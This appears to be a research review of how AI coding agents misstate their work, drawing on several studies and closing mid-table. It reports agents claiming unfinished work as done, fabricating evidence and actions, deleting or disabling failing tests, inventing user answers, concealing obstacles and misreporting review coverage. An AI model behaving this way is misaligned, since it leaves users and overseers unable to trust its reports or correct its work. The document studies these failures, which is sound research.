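A definition of done is a written list of conditions that work must meet before anyone calls it finished. For a login page, it might require that a new user can sign in on the live site, not only that the code runs on a developer's laptop. None of these studies tested such a list. The closest evidence comes from the one project in the state study with no misreporting, where staff and auditors had met and agreed on what the reports should contain. Keil and colleagues credit this agreement, but the auditors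 also insisted on attending that project's monthly steering meetings, which may have mattered as much.

One objection is that people who see the list of checks will tailor their reports to it. The state's auditors feared that managers would do this, so they asked the researchers not to show the agencies their list of more than 100 checks. Keil and colleagues recommend openness instead. They expect fewer evasions if each side knows the other's techniques, though they say this needs testing. For a definition of done, openness seems better because people need to know which conditions they have to meet. Those conditions should describe results that are hard to fake, such as a successful sign-in, and a reviewer can still make a few unannounced checks.

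Ford and Sterman recommend rewarding people who disclose problems early. Their simulation shows what a project would gain if concealment stopped, but not that rewards would stop it. One project manager's experience in the state study suggests why people might doubt a promise of rewards. He reportedly told the auditors that his superiors had ordered him to resubmit a year-old plan without changes, and shortly afterwards he lost his reporting duties. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not establish why he lost them.

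Early warnings also help only if someone acts on them. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) concerns decision makers who receive bad news, treat it as irrelevant and carry on. It links this partly to an illusion of control and partly to the role of the person who brings the news. Iacovou told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who don't take warnings seriously risk making employees even more reluctant to give them.

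## Ways an agent's report misstates its work

In the state study, managers reported one project as complete when about a month of work remained. Coding agents make similar claims, but their sessions leave transcripts, so researchers can find where a report differs from the work. Yang and colleagues did this for 339 claims and sorted the errors into four categories with eleven subtypes.

Yang and colleagues looked for SWE-chat sessions in which a user challenged something the agent had reported and the agent conceded. A concession is weak evidence that the report was wrong, because an agent may concede just to agree with the user. They therefore also checked each claim against the records and left out any they couldn't confirm or refute that way. Two coders labeled the rest. Their mean kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.757, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for fairly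 subtle distinctions, though some claims could reasonably have been labeled differently.

| Category | Claims | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | Completeness (110), handling of particular conditions (71), intermediate results offered as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Check outcomes (21), actions taken (13), quantities (11) |
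| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect technical rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Wrong object (13), wrong version or state (12), wrong source (3) |

A claim can carry several labels, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

### Overstated success

In one session, the user wanted merged changes delivered to an existing pull request, which took its code from a branch in a contributor's fork (their own copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed and still showed conflicts.

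Another task was to let people choose a domain from a dropdown list on a web page. The agent updated a form and the server code behind it. The project built successfully, and the agent reported that "All changes are in place". But the page's separate inline controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. The build didn't catch this because the code would compile with or without the missing dropdowns.

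False claims that code works under particular conditions are harder to catch than overstated claims of completeness, because the code works some of the time. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The change had no effect on the user's search page, because every request from that page set its own limit of 100, which overrode the default.

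The missing database tables from the start of this report are an example of the last subtype, as is the plugin that started only with a mock client. In both cases, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked.

Asking the agent to check again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item check that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including running code, and that 10 of 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

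### Misreported observations

Claims in this category misstate the record, such as what a command returned or what the agent changed. The agent mentioned earlier that filtered its checker's output was using Biome, which checks code for errors and formatting problems. The agent kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean".

Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print its "No fixes applied" summary alongside warnings. The phrase means only that Biome changed nothing. The agent had also run build and translation checks that did succeed, which probably made the overall verdict more convincing.

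Another agent created a tooltip, a small explanation that appears beside a control, and reported "7 locations updated". One of the seven was a button on a chart. The agent had imported the tooltip into the chart's file but never attached it to the button. Because that file was in the list of changed files, a reviewer who only skimmed the list would not have noticed the error.

### Evidence from the wrong version

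A misattributed claim relies on real evidence that belongs to something else. One agent wrote a fix for a project's release process, pushed it and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. The branch contained the new code, but a merged pull request doesn't pick up later changes.

In another session, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. This seems to be one of the more dangerous errors in the collection, because nobody has a reason to investigate a service that looks healthy.

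Misattribution can be hard to distinguish from overstated success. The agent that reported "Done" had also made a real push that never reached the pull request. Yang and colleagues classed that claim as overstated completeness because the requested delivery was unfinished. They classed the "already on that PR" claim as misattribution because it placed a new commit in a version that didn't contain it. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, but readers shouldn't put too much weight on the exact share of cases in each category.

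### Unproven explanations

In the silent audio case, the agent blamed one component without isolating it as the cause. The app played sound through a chain of processing steps, and this component was the last step, producing the stream for the audio player.

A replacement built successfully, but that didn't show why the original was silent. A later version bypassed the wider processing chain and worked. This is consistent with the agent's explanation, but also with a fault in any of the other steps the new version skipped.

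Reporting an unproven cause can do harm even when the repair succeeds. The next developer may avoid a component that works, or leave the real fault in place, where it may break another feature.

Agents also state technical rules that are wrong. One agent explained a missing "Fractor is done!" message by claiming that the tool Fractor doesn't print it during a dry run, a trial run that makes no changes. The user replied with dry-run output that contained the message, which disproved the rule but left the missing message unexplained.

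### A real action and a wider outcome

In most of these cases, the agent had done something real and then claimed an outcome that the action didn't establish. It had pushed code, but not necessarily to the right branch, or had seen a healthy result that didn't necessarily come from the new version. Sometimes the agent could easily have checked. Opening the pull request would have shown the conflicts, and the deployment result included the commit it applied to.

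Checking that an agent did what it described would therefore miss many of these errors. A reviewer who looked for the 225 passing tests and the push would have found both. The reviewer needs to ask what else must be true for the claim to hold, then look for evidence of it.

Some agents report actions they never took. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users had reported on GitHub. Of these, 86 involved unsupported claims of actions and 53 involved fabricated evidence. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying anything that already existed, but the agent changed a configuration file. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change and said a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there.

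The two collections probably differ because the researchers found their cases in different ways. People tend to complain publicly after something has gone badly wrong, and Al Hasan and Biswas rated nearly 60% of their incidents high or critical in severity. They also had to rely mostly on users' accounts, which often left out the original prompts. The SWE-chat cases come from ordinary sessions with transcripts and include small errors, such as a wrong count of to-do files.

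### Why passing tests don't settle a claim

Agents most naturally cite tests as evidence. Tests are better than nothing, but a test can pass for a reason unrelated to the agent's claim. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a framework for building websites.

Programs often hold output back briefly before sending it on, and a "flush" sends it immediately. In Django, calling flush on one wrapper object had no effect, and a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was asked to fix this. It instead made the wrapper flush after every write. The project's test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The two writes had each caused a flush, so the test passed, and the model claimed to have fixed the bug.

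Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes and called flush directly. Nothing happened, so the requested function still didn't work. The change had also made the wrapper crash with any output object that could write but not flush. Another small model, Devstral, repaired the function properly but got exactly the same result on the original test, so that test could not distinguish the two repairs.

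This is one bug, but a larger study found related problems in tests that agents write for themselves. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked six models to program engineering simulations, such as how a plate bends under load. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers examined all 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation to see how the agents' own checks had fallen short. A submission could have several problems.

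| Problem with the agent's checks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They left out relevant cases | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape |
| They covered only general properties | 70.3% | The agent took a symmetrical matrix as a sign that the formulas were right |
| They shared an error with the code | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter the same way in both |
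| The agent accommodated a failure | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code afterwards | 6.0% | The untested revision gave a negative value for accumulated deformation |
| They were too lenient | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected answer, so zero would pass |

Shared errors are especially hard for a reviewer to catch. The transcript shows a real test that passed and a final version that hasn't changed since, so only someone who knows what the parameter means can see the mistake. By contrast, a reviewer can spot a late change by comparing times.

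These shares describe failed submissions, so they don't measure how often a passing test misleads. Three judge models labeled the cases and gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249. A fourth model decided the others.

Late changes also appear in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. It found nine final reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed the work was complete. Six came from tasks to create a new agent, and in four of those six the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

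*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts an agent's claim to have verified its work as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the code. Otherwise the claim is unsupported even if the patch later turns out to be correct, because the agent had no grounds for the claim at the time.

Tests written by people are a stronger check, but they also leave gaps. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied repairs that three AI tools had made to real software bugs. Of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, but when the researchers inspected such repairs by hand, they judged 28.6% of those they inspected to be certainly incorrect.

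METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pull requests written by agents. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human work that had originally been accepted. Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem, but some only had poor style, and in those cases a report that the bug was fixed could still be true. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

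### What the shares leave out

The taxonomy includes only misstatements that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so it probably overrepresents overstated success. A user who restarts a server and gets the same error knows at once that something is wrong, but users may never notice a false explanation of a bug that has gone away. The proportions of each type could therefore be quite different among unnoticed misstatements.

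The starting material may bias the results in the same direction. Yang and colleagues began with problems that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* had labeled "Inaccurate Self-Reporting", which it describes as prematurely claiming success, completion or readiness. A collection that started there would very likely consist mostly of overstated success. The 69.3% is therefore good evidence that such claims are common among the errors users complain about, but weaker evidence about reporting errors in general.

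Leaving out claims that the records couldn't settle also favors well-documented problems. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that the earlier study annotated, so other models may have a different mix of errors.

### The cost of putting a false report right

After a user challenged a report, resolving the problem took an average of 4.29 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took at least 32 minutes of recorded time. Agents made about 35 tool calls per case on average, with a median of 19.

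These figures cover both finishing the work and correcting the report. In the pull request case, the agent first tried another push under the expected branch name, which changed nothing. It then found that the pull request came from the contributor's fork, connected to the fork, pushed the merge there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. Much of this work would have remained even if the original report had been accurate, but the user would have known about it without having to find the conflicts first.

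Even a wrong number can end up in more than one place. The agent that miscounted the to-do files had to correct a status file as well as its message, and the correction went through a pull request before the user downloaded it.

Users were also dissatisfied more often. Yang and colleagues labeled 40.28% of the 849 user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of an equal number of comparison messages. A user's first challenge to a report is likely to be a complaint, but when the researchers excluded those messages, 30.71% of the rest were still dissatisfied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false report, because the researchers didn't match the comparison messages by the state of the work, and software that still doesn't work annoys users even when an agent describes it honestly.

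The recorded minutes include waiting and can omit work done outside the session, so they poorly measure the user's own work. Some users had taken over the checking. One rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and told the agent it was "broken still". Another reported that a Windows fix was still failing its automated checks and offered to move the session to a Windows machine so the agent could test it there.

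## Work that is dropped without being mentioned

Silent scope reduction means doing less than the user asked without saying so. It can be harder to catch than the errors in the previous section because every sentence of the report may be true, and users can't challenge a gap they don't know about.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that the research organization Transluce found in a real session. An agent was removing a program's auto-commit feature and had to update the integration tests, which check that parts of the program work together. It deleted one test that was failing. In its reasoning, the agent noted "There's one test that I removed" and added that most of the core functionality was intact. In its report to the user, it put a check mark beside "Integration Tests Converted" and listed "16 tests converted" for the file that had contained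 the deleted test.

The count may be correct, but the user could not tell from it that the agent had deleted another test. Deleting a test is sometimes right, for example when the feature it covers no longer exists, and this job did involve removing a feature. But the only problem the agent mentioned in its reasoning was that the test was failing. Transluce distinguishes repairing a test from gaming it by whether the test can still catch the same faults, so adding a required field to a test's sample data is a repair, but deleting the check that failed is not.

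### Other ways to do less than asked

Agents also skip steps. In another session Transluce reviewed, an agent said a pull request was ready to merge, although it had never launched the required code review agents.

An agent can narrow a requirement instead. The user in the previous section who wanted a dropdown list got one in a form, but the page's inline controls still used text boxes. An agent that does this may not have noticed that the request covered more.

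Some agents turn off a check instead of deleting it. One agent was working on test files in TypeScript, a language that checks whether code uses each kind of data correctly. It considered fixing the type errors, then wrote a loop that put a line disabling type checking at the top of files in two directories. Leaving this out of its report would be silent scope reduction.

A stub is placeholder code used where a working implementation should be. It can be hard to notice because the program still runs. Suppose a user asks for shipping costs based on weight and distance, and the agent writes a function that always returns $5.99. A test that only checks for a positive price will pass. The developer Goedecke complains about agents' related habit of writing fallback code instead of the algorithm the user asked for.

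An agent can work around an obstacle and not mention it. In one planning process, the agent was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer to all sixteen calls. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It saved the results in a decisions file, committed the file and presented a summary of a dozen product decisions. The user, who had never seen any questions, was confused about where the answers had come from.

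### When a gap counts as disclosed

Many reports contain some sort of hedge, so "silent" needs a definition. Transluce counts a gap as disclosed only if the agent names it. For example, "I couldn't test the browser UI, so treat that as unverified" discloses a gap, but a general invitation to get in touch about any issues doesn't. The disclosure can be brief and appear anywhere in the same message, but naming one gap doesn't disclose another.

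By this standard, the agent that deleted the test needed only one more line, such as "I deleted one failing test from resume_test.go and did not replace it."

Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false claims, because finding one meant checking the entire transcript. It decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Its researchers saw cases where an agent could easily have done more, but struggled to prove neglect. Such problems are easier to identify when researchers know in advance exactly what the agent has to cover.

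### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and recorded which ones they opened. The researchers planted defects in each of the five scenarios in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, to see what an incomplete review missed.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
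|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
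| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Each agent had to write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review. The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files. They made sure each set of files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model they tested. The largest set filled 76% of the smallest window.

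Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' harnesses, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents saw just one line that appeared in no other file, even in a search result. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

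Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model sorted the reports on these 774 incomplete reviews. In 52.8% of the reports, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. In total, 80.4% of the reports were misleading. When the researchers had the judge repeat its verdicts eight times, the verdicts were unanimous for 91% of the reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the total.

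For every model, more than half of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports contained a claim of full coverage, whereas 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 just didn't mention the unfinished part.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them "in full". It found none of the three errors. GPT-5.6-terra was misleading in a subtler way during a release check. It correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules.

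The cases where agents dropped work without mentioning it are less clear-cut than the false claims. A targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large project, and someone who wants the main risks may not care whether the agent opened every file. Still, the agents had been asked to describe their scope and could have done so in one sentence. Claude Opus 5 did this well in one proof review, where it reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

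These rates describe demanding reviews, not coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Opus. They chose large sets of files and scattered the evidence for the defects, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. Five scenarios are also a small sample of the reviews people ask for. Models may behave differently if they suspect a test, though the researchers tried to make the requests look ordinary.

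### What the incomplete reviews missed

Smyth and colleagues checked whether each agent's brief identified the planted defects.

| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files out and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread text explains most of the missed defects, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim probably didn't cause the higher miss rate, but it does harm afterwards because the user sees no reason to look again.

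The figure for honest admissions is the highest in the table. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where errors were also harder to detect, so the figure doesn't mean that honesty makes a review worse. It does show that a candid report can accompany a poor review. Telling a user that 113 proofs are unread lets them read those proofs or send another agent, when they might otherwise have signed off the review as complete. The user needs to act on the admission, because the remaining files may well contain something serious.

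Even the agents that touched every file missed nearly a third of the defects. Sometimes they had not read the relevant lines, and sometimes they had read a defect but not reported it. To investigate, the researchers gave a model just one of the faulty proofs and asked it to sign off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without saying it had changed anything. It also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that the model recognized a familiar argument and described the version it expected instead of checking the one it was given.

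### Subagents read more but don't fix the reports

An obvious remedy for unread files is to divide them among several agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT models on the same five scenarios. They required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600, with otherwise identical instructions.

Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%. The agents also reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

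But the share of those incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Agents explicitly claimed full coverage less often, but they more often failed to disclose that the review was incomplete. The increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models, because the GPT models were already misleading in nearly all of their incomplete reviews.

Users were less likely to receive a misleading report with subagents, so this is not a case against using them. Those percentages work out to about 276 misleading reports without subagents and 183 with them. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been unusual. Claude Opus 5 had only six, which is too few for a reliable percentage. But when a team of agents does miss something, it is very unlikely to disclose that in its report.

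The experiment doesn't show why. The main agent may not have information about which files its subagents skipped. If so, having each subagent list the files it didn't read would help, but the researchers did not try this.

### What a summary leaves out

The files in a review are easy to count, but most coding work has no comparable list of items. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich instead compared reports with everything the agent did and what it had planned to do. A small invented example can illustrate their two measures, omission and repair.

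Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit some code and run the tests. It then makes six tool calls: read, read, edit, read, edit, read. It never runs the tests, but reports, "I updated the code and ran the tests."

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report matches. Each claim can match at most one action. Here the first claim matches an edit and the second matches nothing, so the report leaves out five of the six actions and omission is 5/6, or about 83%.

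Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. The researchers reduce all three records to types of action, so the example report becomes "edit, run". They count how many of its steps they can find in the same order in the plan, allowing for gaps, and divide by the number of steps in the report. They do the same with the log, then subtract:

repair = (steps matched in the plan ÷ steps in the report) − (steps matched in the log ÷ steps in the report)

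The plan contains both steps in order, which gives 2/2. The log contains only the edit, which gives 1/2. Repair is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did, and a negative score means the reverse.

In real sessions, omission averaged 90.6%, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that matched some of the claims was too lenient, which could only have made omission look lower. The researchers also gave a model each report without the log and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

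Any short report will have a high omission rate. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, even an accurate report of that length would omit 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate is a weak sign that this will happen.

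Omission also doesn't measure the opposite problem, a claim with no matching action. In one session from the study, the agent reported "All tests pass," but its log contained only file reads and text searches of the test files.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Report length can't explain the repair scores as easily. Agents often changed course, abandoning 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated repair for the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. The median was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan.

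But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans. Reports were usually closer to the log when the agent had carried out every planned step in order, and usually closer to the plan when the agent had departed from it the most. The correlation between departure and repair was 0.55, and the relationship held after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the three records.

A positive score doesn't prove that a report is false. If the agent in the example had run the tests before editing the code, both of its claims would be true, but Repair would still be 0.5 because the report gives the steps in the planned order. The change in order can matter, since tests that ran before an edit don't cover it, but reporting the wrong order isn't the same as inventing a test run.

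Some of the correlation may also come from how the measures work. Departure and repair both depend on how well the log matches something else, so a log with few of the planned steps can raise both scores. The result is still a good reason to compare a report with the original plan. If a planned step appears in the report, a reviewer should look for it in the transcript, especially if the agent changed course.

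### Obstacles that agents conceal

Sometimes an agent drops part of the work because it can't do it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 tasks with ordinary obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file. An honest agent only has to report the problem. The table gives the share of cases in which agents didn't report it, averaged across eleven models.

| Obstacle | Failures not disclosed |
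|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% |
| The file opened but lacked the necessary information | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one nearby | 53.6% |
| The agent had to download a document but had no download tool | 72.1% |
| The document did not exist online | 60.7% |

One agent couldn't find the dose of a drug it had been asked about, so it picked a number and gave a plausible explanation. Others wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as if they had downloaded it. In 22.3% of the tasks with no download tool and 45.0% of those where the document didn't exist, they did this and gave no indication that the file was synthetic.

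GPT-5 had a rate of zero on the nonexistent documents. It still often wrote a substitute file, but it consistently labeled the content as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. However, it failed to disclose a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases.

Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception, but their definition only requires a report to make the work look more successful than it was. They tested models from 2025 or earlier on tasks that involved reading and downloading documents rather than writing software, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current coding agents. Their experiments on what changes the rates are more useful.

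Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Removing this requirement reduced undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models the researchers tested. A multiple-choice answer leaves no obvious place to say that a file wouldn't open, so the required format seems to have caused some of these omissions. Asking only for a download, with no analysis afterwards, had a smaller effect, reducing undisclosed download failures by 2.5 to 20 points.

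A brief instruction not to guess and to report any problems also reduced the share of failures that the agents concealed, from 63.8% to 25.0% for one DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5.

In a later version of the work, Guo and colleagues gave the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. When the reading tool was broken, undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. The new tool helped much less when the agent could use a similar file instead, with undisclosed substitutions falling only from 52.5% to 45.0%.

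## How often reports mislead in real use

Rates of misleading reports in studies of real coding sessions range from 0.1% to more than 37%. Most of these studies don't contradict each other, because they count different things and set different thresholds.

| Study | Result | Unit counted | Threshold | Judge | What the study could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% of 435 | Reports, one per session | At least one unfaithful claim | One researcher, with a second verifying | Claims that the records could not settle |
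| Zhang, SWE-chat | 34.7% of 4,788 | Sessions | At least one misleading statement about the work | Claude Opus 5 | Many omissions |
| Zhang, SWE-chat, severe cases | 1.8% of 4,788 | Sessions | Flagrant, or with serious consequences | Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol challenging each severe verdict | Harm that the transcript did not prove |
| Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% of 3,627, including 0.1% severe | Sessions | As for SWE-chat | As for SWE-chat | As for SWE-chat |
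| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 22.58% of 16,118 | Episodes in which a developer pushed back | The agent misreported the status of its work | GPT-5.4, which researchers checked on samples | Anything the developer did not object to in the chat |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 35.3% of 20,641 | Claims | No logged action supports the claim | Matching rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whether a claimed outcome was true |

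An inaccurate report was the problem in 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected to something, not in 22.58% of all sessions.

### Why one study finds a third and another finds 2%

Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After they removed unsuitable ones, 435 reports remained. They counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one unfaithful claim, however minor. For example, one agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button to see the next page, which they would discover in seconds.

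With 435 reports, chance could move the result by about 4.5 percentage points either way. The true share could also be higher, because reports stayed in the total even if some of their claims could not be settled. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

Zhang found misleading statements in a similar share of SWE-chat sessions, 34.7%. This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because two differences in method have opposite effects on the rate. Zhang's judge model read everything the agent had written for the user in a session, including pull request descriptions, so it had more chances to find a problem. But it counted a statement only if the agent could easily have given an accurate account and a reasonable user would have been misled.

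The 34.7% consists of 32.9% that were not severe and 1.8% (about 86 sessions) that were. The same judge read the same sessions, so the gap between 34.7% and 1.8% comes from the threshold for severity. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as untested code reaching a live service. The judge was not allowed to call an honest mistake severe, and when in doubt it had to rate a case as not severe.

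The case in which the agent invented sixteen answers and attributed them to the user counted as severe. In a milder case, a user reported that a "Memories" link was missing from a dashboard. The agent deployed the code for the link and ran several checks that succeeded, but its request for the dashboard only returned a redirect to the sign-in page. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page. The judge's instructions class this as misleading but not severe, because the user could check by glancing at the screen.

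Rates in Transluce's own sessions were far lower, at 5.7% overall and 0.1% severe, with the same judge and instructions. The difference could come from the tasks, the models or how Transluce's staff direct their agents, but these figures aren't enough to tell which. A few users can also strongly affect the rate of a rare event. In the same study, one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened a review or check of its work.

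Claude Opus 4.6 was used in 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Zhang's judge checked for misleading statements, so the results mostly describe that model. The rate was 17.4% for Opus 4.7 and 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but each had fewer than 50 sessions. Developers also gave the models different work, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The results may not hold for newer models.

All of the SWE-chat figures also come from a collection biased toward sessions that went well. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform, where developers can assign a task directly to an agent. Nearly all of these sessions come from one agent, GitHub Copilot, but studying their reports would at least provide a check on the SWE-chat figures from a separate source.

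### Counting claims instead of reports

A report with one wrong claim may still be mostly right. Of the 2,356 claims that Yang and colleagues could settle, about one in five (484) were unfaithful, a count inferred from the accuracy figures they give for their automatic detector.

Unfaithful claims were concentrated in a few reports. Of the 162 reports with a problem, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The first two groups account for at most 148 of the 484 unfaithful claims, so the other 57 reports, 13% of the sample, contain nearly 70%. Longer reports have more claims that could be wrong, which may explain some of this concentration. Even so, a reader who finds one false claim has good reason to check the others.

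Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got a higher figure, with 35.3% of claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from it. They compared their judge model's verdicts with their own on 99 of the harder claims. The model marked 67% as supported, while the human reader marked only 36%, so they regard 35.3% as a lower bound.

The figure is a lower bound on claims without a matching action, and not all of those claims are false. About a third of the claims in the collection concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, which a list of actions often can't confirm or refute. But some of the unsupported claims look plainly wrong. For example, one agent reported "Created PR #117" after a session in which it had only inspected an automated test run and read some files.

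### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded 46% of the candidates because the conversation did not support them. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

GPT-5.4 also labeled the type of problem, sometimes giving an episode more than one label. Inaccurate self-reporting was the third most common type, after breaking a developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%).

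The 22.58% corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. If each had occurred in a different session, 17.7% of sessions would have had one. The true share is lower if any session had more than one, but the paper's headline percentage isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

Even 17.7% is well below the one-third share that researchers found by reading transcripts. A lower figure is expected, because a false report counts only if a developer notices it and objects in the chat. If the developer fixes the code without commenting, the report isn't counted. The gap doesn't measure what share of false reports developers notice, though, because more than 70% of these sessions came from outside SWE-chat and many involved other agents.

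### A rising share with a falling rate

The same study tracked complaints from February 2025 to April 2026. Over those fifteen months, problems per user turn (each message from the developer) fell significantly, with the fitted trend dropping by about 12 problems per 100 turns. But inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remaining problems.

It would be easy to conclude that agents were misreporting their work more often. But the frequency of misreporting depends on two numbers:

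misreports per turn = problems per turn × share of problems that are misreports

Suppose developers raise 100 problems in 1,000 turns, and 20 of them concern false reports. A year later, they raise 50 problems in 1,000 turns, and 13 concern false reports. False reports have risen from 20% to 26% of problems, but have fallen from 20 to 13 per 1,000 turns. Because the total halved, false reports would have become more frequent only if their share had more than doubled.

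The study's data show a similar contrast between developers who used agents inside a code editor and those who used them from the command line, where they type instructions in a text window. Misreports made up a larger share of the problems on the command line, but there were fewer problems there overall.

| Setting | Problems per 100 turns | Share that were misreports | Misreports per 100 turns (approximate) |
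|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | 13.2 | 20.36% | 2.7 |
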